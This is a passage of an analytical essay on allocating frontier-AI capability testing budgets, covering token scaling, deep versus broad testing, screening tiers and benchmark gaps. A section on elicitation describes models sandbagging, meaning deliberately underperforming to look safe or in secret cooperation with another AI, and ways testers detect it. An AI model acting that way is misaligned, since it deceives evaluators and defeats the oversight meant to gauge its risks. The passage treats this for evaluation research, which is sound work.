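The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect budgets that were already generous, since AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. This doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where the score hardly moved even though the budget rose more than six-hundredfold.

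### Deciding when to stop

AISI wants evaluators to report a capability curve, which shows a model's score at every token budget up to the cap, instead of a single score. Testers can draw the curve without extra runs by recording how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, then plotting the share of runs that had succeeded within each budget.

McFadyen and colleagues check whether the curve is still rising at the cap by looking at the last doubling of the budget. Where *y*(*B*) is the score with a budget of *B* tokens, they calculate

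*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which estimates how many percentage points another tenfold increase would add if the trend continued. They treat anything below one point as a plateau. A model that scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million has a *g* of about 3.3, so it is still improving. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's narrower cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

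A flat curve can have more than one cause. On *The Last Ones*, the oldest and newest of five models both plateaued. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve, has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues count a task only if at least two separate runs solve it, which excludes lucky successes. Once reach stopped rising in one domain, testers would have a reason to use their remaining tokens in another. In most of the cyber results, reach is still rising.

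Irregular suggests a different measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose testers make 20 attempts at each of three budgets. At $2 an attempt, one succeeds, so a success costs $40. At $10 an attempt, six succeed, at about $33 each. At $30 an attempt, seven succeed, at about $86 each. The cost per success falls at first because more attempts have time to finish, then rises because the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget where it is lowest.

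Stopping at the low point makes sense when the attacker is a criminal trying to make money. It makes less sense when the attacker is a state that wants to get into one particular power grid, because the seventh success in the example still shows something the model can do, and a state can easily afford $86. The low point will also move as token prices fall.

Testers could save money if short runs predicted the results of long ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find that success rises smoothly with token budget across a whole set of tasks, but much more sharply on individual tasks, where the rise tends to fall within a fairly narrow range of budgets. They see both opportunities and limits for prediction. One likely limit is that success on a task at 30 million tokens may be hard to predict from repeated failure at 10 million.

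### When a failed attempt does limit the risk

Redwood Research gives the most careful account of what testers must show before a clean result can count as an upper bound on risk. When the risk comes from human attackers, testers must show that they have more labour and skill than the attackers.

This comparison holds only until elicitation methods improve. Researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods, which attackers can use too, so the developer has to repeat the elicitation. Testing biology deeply therefore commits part of next year's budget as well as this year's. Repeating the tests works only if the model stays on the developer's servers. Once anyone can download it, the testers would have to outdo the whole machine-learning research community, which Redwood Research considers unrealistic.

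The model itself might also cause harm, and in that case it may do worse in a test than in real use because it is reluctant to do harm, imitates how a person would answer, or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming to look safe). Redwood Research describes two ways to deal with this.

Prompting a helpful-only model takes less work. Training a model to help with everything should remove a general reluctance to do harm, since that reluctance would show up during training too. It might not remove sandbagging that the model reserves for the few tasks that matter most. Testers would have to argue separately that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely, for example because the model can't work out how to do it, or because its scores follow the usual trend and it fails hard tasks more often than easy ones. Redwood Research thought that models from about early 2025 were not capable of it. Testers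 must repeat the argument for each stronger model.

The more expensive way is to fine-tune the model on some examples of the dangerous task and test it on others. If the model would sandbag on the test examples, it should also sandbag on the training examples, where training can correct it. Redwood Research points out that this reasoning fails when tasks are scarce. If ten dangerous tasks are split in half, secretly cooperating with another AI might be in the test half, and the model could sandbag on that task alone. Training can also fall short when the model is better at a task than the people demonstrating it, or when it avoids trying the strategies that training would reward.

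Testers can check their methods on models trained to hide an ability, as in *The Elicitation Game*. If elicitation recovers many kinds of hidden ability, it will probably recover others, although a model that learned to underperform on its own may not respond the same way. Testers can also leave a safety margin for abilities that elicitation misses.

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, requires many tasks for each dangerous skill. A team with two or three tasks in each of ten domains couldn't fine-tune properly in any of them, which is a reason to test fewer domains in more depth.

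### Whether a few domains carry most of the harm

The claim that harm is concentrated in a few domains rests mainly on judgement. For example, according to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, from early 2025, Anthropic had worked out that the added risk from biological weapons would become significant if a model improved a novice's chances of acquiring one fivefold. Anthropic was unsure whether cyber attacks posed a catastrophic risk at all.

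Almost all the evidence that extra elicitation keeps revealing more capability comes from cyber security, while a developer that saw harm as concentrated placed it in other domains, which complicates the case for depth. However, Anthropic's doubt about cyber risk may be out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 4 of 13 medium-difficulty cyber tasks, but McFadyen and colleagues note that Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. If such models have made cyber attacks a potentially catastrophic risk, cyber security would be a domain where harm is severe and extra elicitation is useful.

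It would also mean that the domains that deserved a deep test changed within about a year. Testers who spent their whole budget on biology in early 2025 would have had a good reason to, but they would still have needed to start again.

### Where returns may flatten

AISI thinks that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying out an exploit. A model that gives medical advice gets no such feedback, which may be why HealthBench scores stayed flat. Extra computing also seems to help little in much of biology. When Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for longer, it improved on only one of four multiple-choice tests of laboratory skills. Experts who graded its answers to questions about biological weapons also saw little benefit.

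*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also reports limits. Across ten leading models and a broad mix of tasks, performance plateaued as runs got longer. Running more attempts in parallel had limited value because the models often couldn't tell which of their answers was right. METR (2026) judges that, on most tasks today, the returns to spending flatten sooner for agents than for people. A human expert given another month may keep making progress after an agent has stalled.

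Advocates of depth can answer that a plateau depends on how the test works. On HealthBench itself, letting models submit several answers raised the share of satisfactory results by 14 percentage points. Dividing a fixed token budget among ten separate runs instead of one raised that share from 50% to 78%. This gain helps only someone who can recognise the best answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that models on HealthBench often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A trained biologist might notice this, but the novices who most worry testers probably would not.

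Some models improve when allowed more messages, even on tasks where they cannot check the answer. *Proof of Time* (2026) had agents judge scientific ideas using only material from before the outcome was known. Most models did much better with a limit of 50 messages than with 15, although OpenAI's tended to level off earlier.

Plateaus also move as models improve, so a plateau measured on older models is a poor reason to keep the budget low for newer ones. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a plateau among the models of every period it covers, but later models could make productive use of larger budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, though their gains shrank.

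Together, these results support deep automated testing in cyber security and software. They do not settle the question for biology, because medical conversations and multiple-choice questions are very different from the work of making a pathogen.

### Cheap tokens and scarce experts

A more serious difficulty is that evaluators may be able to afford large token budgets without testing fewer domains. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its narrower cyber collection would cost about $3,550 per model. Any serious evaluator could pay that and still test other domains. The token studies are a good reason to stop setting low token caps wherever automated tasks already exist, but a much weaker reason to test only a few domains.

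The choice is mainly about how to use skilled labour, as the biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, either with the model or with only basic internet resources, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, though scores varied widely among those who used it. Deloitte's experts also spent three days questioning the model.

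Deep testing can produce a better measurement and still leave the tester unsure what it means. In one long virology exercise, which Anthropic developed with Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the model scored 69.7%. A score below 50% would have ruled out the danger and one above 80% would have pointed to it, so the result was inconclusive.

Advocates of depth reply that $10 covers only the tokens. Somebody also has to write tasks hard enough to challenge a strong model and build environments that stay stable throughout a long run. They add that the longest tasks are expensive to run. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing piece of software. If 50 million tokens cost $60, the most AISI paid for a run, a billion would cost about $1,200 per attempt.

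Advocates of deep testing can also argue that the scarcity of experts favours concentrating on a few projects, since a few hours of a virologist's time on each of several may achieve nothing. This is persuasive within biology but less so between domains, because specialists can't move from one to another. An organisation that already employs specialists in several fields gains little by leaving some of them idle. The trade-off is harder for an organisation that has yet to hire specialists, or whose engineers must build every domain's tests themselves.

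### No amount of testing proves inability

In its 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview, METR found nothing beyond the abilities of the best public models, but reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A bigger budget doesn't remove this problem. If success keeps rising with the logarithm of tokens, another tenfold increase could always reveal something new. Critics of deep testing can fairly ask why testers should spend so much on one domain if they will still only be able to conclude that they have found nothing so far.

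The best answer is Redwood Research's comparison with attackers, under which testers need only show that they tried harder than the people they are worried about, left a margin for error and will try again when methods improve. A well-funded team can meet that standard when the attacker is a lone amateur using a model through a company's website. It probably can't when the attacker is a state or when thieves have copied the model, and the thoroughness of the test then matters less than whether the company can keep the model secure.

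Stein-Perlman has a more basic doubt about both light and deep tests. Companies rarely explain what result would change their minds, and Stein-Perlman does not expect evaluation results to have much effect on their decisions about safeguards or release. If so, deeper elicitation gives a company more accurate results but is unlikely to change what it does.

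## The case for covering many domains

Testing a few domains deeply works only if testers choose the right ones, and advocates of broad coverage doubt that anyone can. They argue that nobody knows where danger will appear first, and that testers will get no warning of danger in a domain they skip. They also expect the first tests in a domain to teach more than later ones, and worry that a fixed list of priorities draws attention away from new threats. If they are right, testers should do some testing in every domain before testing any of them deeply.

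*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside audits with "comprehensive coverage" of four risk categories: deliberate misuse, such as cyber attacks; unintended behaviour, such as pursuing the wrong goal; poor information security, which could let someone steal a model; and social effects that emerge with use, such as addiction to AI. These categories are so broad that an auditor could cover all four without testing for biological weapons, for example by testing only for cyber attacks under misuse.

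Brundage and colleagues want thorough audits in which auditors see confidential information. They accept that a single audit may specialise, provided that the field as a whole covers companies' AI systems, hardware and governance. Applied to risk domains, the same idea would let one organisation test only biology if others reliably tested the rest. Steven Adler, one of the paper's 48 authors, also wants companies to fine-tune models for specific dangerous tasks. Although each author does not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper, a person can favour both depth and coverage, but a fixed budget may not be enough for both.

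### Predicting where danger will appear

In early 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether cyber attacks posed a catastrophic risk. In April 2026, it considered its model Mythos Preview so dangerous in that domain that it launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw), into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of 3 to 13 months.

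*The AI Security Landscape*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, takes the opposite view, that advanced cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend rather than jumping unexpectedly. Both accounts support some breadth of coverage, because even a steady trend is visible only to someone who has been measuring it, which is a reason to have tested cyber skills before they looked dangerous.

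A better reply to the advocates of coverage is that the order in which threats arrived was partly predictable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that cyber threats are arriving faster than others because their environment is already digital and AI development rewards skills that are easy to check. Testers could have used that reasoning years ago to put cyber security near the top of their list.

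It would have been less help in predicting the order in which AI learned different skills within the domain. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) tracks AI in contests where players break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden "flag". Binary exploitation, which means attacking compiled programs, stayed difficult for AI the longest, but agents now reliably solve most of its standard challenges. Only the hardest attacks on operating system kernels and some obscure targets still need people. A tester who had judged binary exploitation too hard for AI would have been right at first but would be wrong now.

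A fixed list of risks can also leave some out. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the scope set at the start of risk management determines which kinds of impact get emphasis. They find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on its prompts and tools. Lists also change. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that within a year the institute's societal impacts team had added criminal misuse and social destabilisation to its work. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks.

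However, light tests in every known domain will not find a threat that nobody has thought of, so the possibility of such threats is an argument for open-ended exploration. UK AISI describes a method called goal-based probing, in which experts give a model a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. This can reveal a dangerous route that nobody had listed, but it takes skilled people, and they usually try each scenario only once. Testers who want protection against surprises should set aside some expert time for exploration as well as adding more domains.

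### What an untested skill hides

Mythos Preview also illustrates the problem of lacking good tests. An attacker needs to find a flaw in software and then exploit it. Epoch AI could measure exploitation, but it found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that still left strong models room to improve. It had to rely on conflicting indirect evidence instead.

Records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme also offered up to $100 million in credits, so the rise may partly reflect people searching more. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Two months after the model's release, Epoch AI still couldn't tell how much better it was than its predecessors at finding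 flaws. Even a modest test would have given an answer if it had been run on each earlier model and was hard enough to leave room for higher scores.

How much you can learn from a small test depends on the kind of test, but for sets of questions, a small number can be enough. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. They used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. On several benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to recover the full score, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%.

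The reason is that most questions are far too easy or too hard for any given model. If a model has probability *P* of passing a question, the information that its answer gives about its ability is

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates models. The value is highest when *P* is one half. A question that the model passes 95% of the time gives only about a fifth as much information, if *a* is the same.

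These benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests and tell the truth, so the savings may not apply to tests of dangerous capabilities. Harder tests show a similar pattern when models answer repeatedly, though. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers within a single run. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions produced 90% of the total gain from resubmitting, while reaching that share on Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. For agent tests that need a realistic network or specialised software, evaluators may still learn nothing in the first weeks, so the case for spreading the budget is weaker.

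### What public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed count of gaps in coverage. The researchers reviewed the public documents of five leading developers to find which benchmarks those companies used, then selected five of the benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 with the capabilities and behavioural tendencies listed in the EU code, such as offensive cyber skills or a tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact). Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers used the one whose labels best matched the experts', Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions.

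The EU code does not specify which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each of its four systemic risks, so Prandi and colleagues decided this themselves. For each risk, they added up the relevant labels and divided by the total number of questions. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Systemic risk | Share of questions | Largest contributors | Questions that test the central ability |
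|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640), bias (56,249) | 642 on manipulation |
| CBRN | 1.7% | Harmful use of abilities (1,857), lawlessness (1,353) | 17 on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent (813) | 0 on evading oversight or self-replication |

Most of the 88.2% comes from MMLU, a huge set of exam questions, where the labelling treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so the figure does not show that developers test manipulation thoroughly. The misalignment questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A question with two relevant labels also counts twice in the shares, and the lawlessness questions count towards both cyber offence and CBRN.

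The shares also don't measure effort. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated network attack, is a single task with 32 milestones, and McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. It would add one question to a count of almost 195,000. If each question in the collection took a thousand tokens, running all of them once would use about as many tokens as two full attempts at *The Last Ones*. A count also leaves out the hours experts spend writing tasks, reading failed runs or questioning a model.

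*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, is more cautious about comparing its own counts. It contains 1,936 general biology questions and 1,533 in chemistry, but only three queries about chemical warfare agents in the part that covers operational misuse. It warns that because its parts count different things, they can be compared only on whether a topic is present or absent. By the same standard, the most reliable results in *Bench-2-CoP* are those showing no coverage at all. None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research, and modest labelling errors would not change this finding much.

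Adding more questions does not necessarily make a test deeper, even when the questions are comparable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) scores the reliability of rankings from nine agent benchmarks, with 1 meaning perfectly reliable. Rankings of specific model-scaffold pairs scored at least 0.935, but rankings of the models themselves, averaged over scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. More tasks could not remove the uncertainty that came from the scaffolds. A tester who runs thousands of tasks with one scaffold may therefore learn much less about the model than about that model-scaffold pair.

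The six benchmarks are also an incomplete record of what companies do. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and confidential evaluations, including those by outside specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic both report using tests from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, but the collection does not include them. The researchers say they wanted to examine what companies publicly offer as evidence. Their study is therefore good evidence that standard public benchmarks leave dangerous gaps, and that a report highlighting many thousands of safety questions could create false assurance, but it is poor evidence of how testers divide their whole budget.

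### Whether a few deep tests can stand in for the rest

The main objection to broad coverage is that abilities in different domains rise together. If a model that is bad at one dangerous task is usually bad at the others, testers can examine a few domains closely and infer how the model would do in the rest.

Researchers have looked for such a pattern with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden abilities that would explain scores on many tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. All three were correlated, and comprehension rose strongly with model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) instead found a general factor behind every test, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Ruan and colleagues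 (2024) found that a few components captured most differences between models and rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Ren and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to safety benchmarks and found that general ability and scale explained many of the high scores. They called it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

Later studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses over 4,000 models and concludes that the usual way of reporting scores understates how closely benchmarks are related. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, where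 1 means that two benchmarks rank models identically.

With a correlation that high, deep tests in a few domains would also provide a lot of evidence about the untested ones. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that each domain has a 10% chance of danger, and that abilities in different domains follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.7. If perfectly reliable deep tests in two domains come back clean, the chance of danger in each untested domain falls to about 4%, which is lower than the 6.3% that remains after a clean result from two weeks of direct testing. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance falls only to about 8%, so the untested domains still need their own tests.

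The correlation relevant to testers is probably lower than 0.7. Epoch AI warns that some of its benchmarks cover models released years apart, and that almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Testers need to know how abilities vary among the newest models, which are much closer together. The results also depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes much of the disagreement about the number of factors to these choices. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) avoids the problem by building a profile of each model from its answers to individually labelled questions, without comparing it with other models.

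Most of this evidence also barely covers dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's categories are maths, coding, reasoning and "other". According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, its general index contained almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build its cyber index. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the general index despite being very capable in its own field. A tester relying on general ability would miss such a model.

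It also matters why abilities have risen together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component captures about half the variation in scores. A second, weaker component mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because they did well on agent tasks but less well on vision and advanced maths. The general component could reflect a single underlying ability, so that improving a model in one area improves it in all of them. Or the abilities could be separate, with developers working on all of them at once. The Claude pattern is mild evidence for the second explanation. If it is right, the correlation could weaken or disappear when a developer concentrates on one kind of work, and a test that found no dangerous ability in biology would give little reassurance about a model heavily trained for coding.

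Safety-related behaviour is even less closely linked to general ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe their eight benchmarks, because a single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would choose harmful actions in biology, chemistry, cyber security and self-proliferation, and found that these choices had little connection with general capability. Testing deeply what a model can do is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it tends to do, which matters most for loss of control.

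### Uneven abilities within a domain

Testers can't always infer one skill from another, even within a single domain. UK AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, and concluded that a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much a model could help in others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar difference between attack and defence. More computing power helped some models in capture-the-flag contests, but had no comparable effect when models investigated attacks using a defender's logs, where success depended more on disciplined use of tools.

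AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The detailed study behind that figure has not yet been published. Some of the drops may be due to chance, since a model that usually solves a task can still fail it when given only a handful of attempts.

*AutoLab* (2026), a set of 36 long research and engineering tasks, has examples that are harder to attribute to chance. Of four newer models, each compared with an older one, three did better overall and one, Qwen 3.6 Plus, did worse. Qwen 3.6 Plus still scored 0.88 on developing AI models but fell to zero or nearly zero on programming graphics chips, solving puzzles and optimising systems. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved overall and at developing AI models but got worse at programming graphics chips.

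The unevenness behind a drop in ability matters to testers because it can also mean that a dangerous skill jumps while the average barely moves. This is a strong argument for testing several skills within each domain, but a weaker one for covering more domains, because it concerns differences between neighbouring skills. A team that spent its whole budget on cyber security could fully address the problem by testing more kinds of attack.

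### When a light test is worth running

The other serious objection is that passing a light test is little evidence that a model is safe. UK AISI largely accepts this about its own quick automated tests, which take a few days and cover many areas. It calls their accuracy low and advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, though it can follow up worrying results with deeper tests. If readers treat a light pass as clearance, broad coverage will create false assurance in every domain tested.

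The objection applies only when a model passes a test, so broad programmes can still catch dangers that appear without special effort. A pass carries much weight only if the test meets some further conditions.

One condition for relying on light tests is that more effort would not have changed the score, as with the longer runs on HealthBench. But on Humanity's Last Exam, scores did not level off before the usual 64,000 tokens for any of the six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested. Testers can measure how scores change with token use once for each generation of models, then use short runs where the scores stay flat. They need to repeat the measurement for each generation because on FrontierMath the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while those of later models generally kept improving.

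The questions must also suit the model's level. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked similar in early comparisons because both scored close to the maximum on several of the cyber benchmarks used. Harder benchmarks later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits. The formula for information explains why the easier benchmarks missed this difference, since a question that both models nearly always pass can barely separate them. The same is true of questions that every model fails, and a clean result on those would be weak evidence of how close a model was to succeeding.

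Testers must also rule out other reasons for a low score. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that refusals can dominate scores on offensive cyber tasks for some recent models, so a light test of a model with safeguards may measure refusals more than skill. Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a check that takes little effort, flagging models that failed easy questions while passing hard ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the check caught at least 80% of cases in which the researchers had instructed a model to be selectively overcautious. A model that had learned by itself to hide an ability might fail in a less obvious pattern.

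In biology, a light test can meet all these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that success on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory. Some tests that use genetic sequences can be solved using simple features such as sequence length, so a high score may not show biological skill either. When testers can afford only written questions, they should report written knowledge as lightly tested and laboratory help as untested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly acknowledges using benchmarks as a stand-in for real help to attackers, and lists three abilities it did not assess: autonomous biological research, the use of specialised biological tools by language models, and general-purpose models of biology.

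## The case for screening widely first

Testers can try to combine coverage with depth by running a cheap test, or screen, in every domain and spending the rest of the budget on costlier deep tests wherever the screen finds signs of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats advice from Barrett and colleagues (2024) to run open benchmarks first and bring in expert testers if the score suggests high potential for misuse. OpenAI's split between "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives" is similar, as is the EU code's use of "lighter-touch" tests to decide how much further testing a model needs.

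Screening widely first assumes that a model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task will almost certainly fail the real one. If that is true, screens can clear most domains within days and save the experts' time for the rest. The risk is that a screen wrongly clears a domain and nobody examines it further.

### Easy for the model or easy for the tester

Some tests are easy because they remove an obstacle that a real attacker would face. HonestCyberEval, for example, points the model to the flawed code and lets it try repeatedly, so a failure on it is informative.

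Other tests, such as a single prompt or a multiple-choice quiz, cost little to run but make the task harder for the model by removing the tools and extra attempts that a real user would give it. GPT-4 Turbo's misleading 5% score on buffer overflows came from such a test.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with "static prompting or simple multiple-choice tests" and argue that a model which clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. This is plausible when the danger is that a model will teach someone a procedure they don't know, because a model that can't answer basic questions about the procedure would teach it poorly. It is much less plausible for an agent that can look things up, run code and correct its own mistakes. Mougan and colleagues don't distinguish between these two cases.

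### The UK institute's three tiers

In October 2024, UK AISI described a three-tier pilot scheme for fitting rigorous tests into the short period before a model's release.

| Tier | Methods | Trigger | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | None, since testing starts here | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, close reading of some successes and failures, some expert testing | Light tests suggest that the model is more capable than earlier leading models in a domain of concern | One to two weeks |
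| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model | A large jump in capability, or worrying results from the standard tier | Several weeks |

To make the light tier quick, the institute designs and reviews its tests and drafts its reports before it receives the model. It also tries to give partial credit for incomplete solutions, so that a test can show how close a model is to succeeding. This helps with screening because a model that completes nine steps out of ten deserves a closer look even though it failed.

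The trigger for the standard tier compares each model with its predecessors, so it catches sudden jumps better than gradual progress. Several small increases could take models past a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. Testers could guard against this by adding a fixed score that always triggers further tests.

UK AISI called the tiers a work in progress and an ideal it had not yet reached. It left open how far results from one tier can replace the more expensive tests in a higher tier. It said they might not because light tests may miss real dangers, or because testers may deliberately set the threshold below the level that would worry them, in which case many alarms will be false.

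No post title on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 mentions a review of the tiers. But AISI's later research helps answer its question for cyber security. AISI found that models could complete much longer cyber tasks with larger token budgets, so a light test with a low token cap is a poor substitute for a heavier one.

### How much testing a regulator can require

The best-developed argument for screening first comes from European law. Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on what proportionality means in practice, and Mougan and colleagues reported the results in *Science* in February 2026. A proportionate evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

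A suitable evaluation provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. It should be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation gives the regulator at least as much information for less burden. Mougan and colleagues plot burden against effectiveness on a graph. Each evaluation method forms a curve, because testers can vary details such as the number of tasks or the software around the model. The necessary evaluations make up the burden-effectiveness frontier.

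In the balancing step, the regulator chooses a point on that frontier. It should accept more burden when a model looks riskier or the risk estimate is uncertain, and should consider the company's size and capacity. Mougan and colleagues suggest finding the right point in stages, starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive, or if the model is too capable for the test to be informative.

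They apply this to one scenario, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheap option. BountyBench is closer to how security professionals work and covers more stages of an attack, but testers have to set up several connected systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, which makes its results statistically stronger, but it appears to be the most expensive to run. Each method offers a different trade-off between cost and strength of evidence, so a regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

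This is a useful way to organise the decision, but it does not show that screening works. Mougan and colleagues place the three methods on the frontier by reasoning about their design, without measuring how much each one reveals or costs. They acknowledge that effectiveness cannot be reduced to a single number and that choosing a point on the frontier takes judgement. Their staged process ends when the evaluators are confident enough, and the EU's precautionary principle favours continuing. An evaluator with one week of access may have to stop long before reaching that confidence.

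### Six domains and twelve weeks again

The earlier worked example can show how good a screen has to be. It has six equally severe domains, each with a 10% chance of danger, and testers have 12 team-weeks. Testing every domain for two weeks leaves 0.364 expected missed dangers. Suppose the testers instead spend one week screening each domain, then six weeks on a deep test of any domain where the screen raises an alarm. The deep test still misses 22% of real dangers.

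Suppose also that a screen catches 80% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe domains. The chance of an alarm in any one domain is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%, so the testers should expect about one alarm across the six. Each deep test takes six weeks, so the whole plan, including the screens, takes about 12 weeks on average. Of the 0.6 dangers expected, the screens miss 20%, or 0.12. The deep tests miss about 22% of the 0.48 that the screens catch, or another 0.107, for a total of 0.227 missed dangers on average.

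If *s* is the share of dangers that the screen catches, the expected number missed is

0.6 × [(1 − *s*) + 0.22*s*].

The table compares several versions of the plan.

| Plan | Expected missed dangers |
|---|---|
| Two weeks in every domain, no screen | 0.364 |
| Screens catch 80%, every alarm gets a six-week deep test | 0.227 |
| Screens catch 40%, every alarm gets a six-week deep test | 0.414 |
| Screens catch 80%, all alarms share six weeks | 0.314 |
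| Screens raise an alarm in every domain, all alarms share six weeks | 0.467 |

Screening first does as well as spreading the budget evenly when the screens catch about 51% of dangers. That is demanding, because an ordinary first week of testing in this example catches only 22%. To catch more, a screen has to be a different kind of test, such as an easier task that a dangerous model would almost always pass. Some harmless models will pass it too, so it will also produce false alarms.

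The 0.227 figure also depends on the testers being able to find more time when they need it. In about 27% of rounds, two or more domains will be flagged, and in about 33% none will be. An institute that tests many models can move weeks from quiet rounds to busy ones, but an outside evaluator with a fixed period of access cannot. If the flagged domains must share six weeks equally, and those weeks go unused in quiet rounds, the testers miss 0.314 dangers on average and the break-even point rises to about 65%.

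A clean result from a screen can be surprisingly informative. If the screen catches 80% of dangers, a clean result lowers the chance of danger in a domain from 10% to 2.4%, about as much as six weeks of deep testing would. If it catches 40%, the chance falls only to 6.9%. The score looks the same either way, so the value of the result depends on knowing how often the screen misses dangers.

### How screens fail

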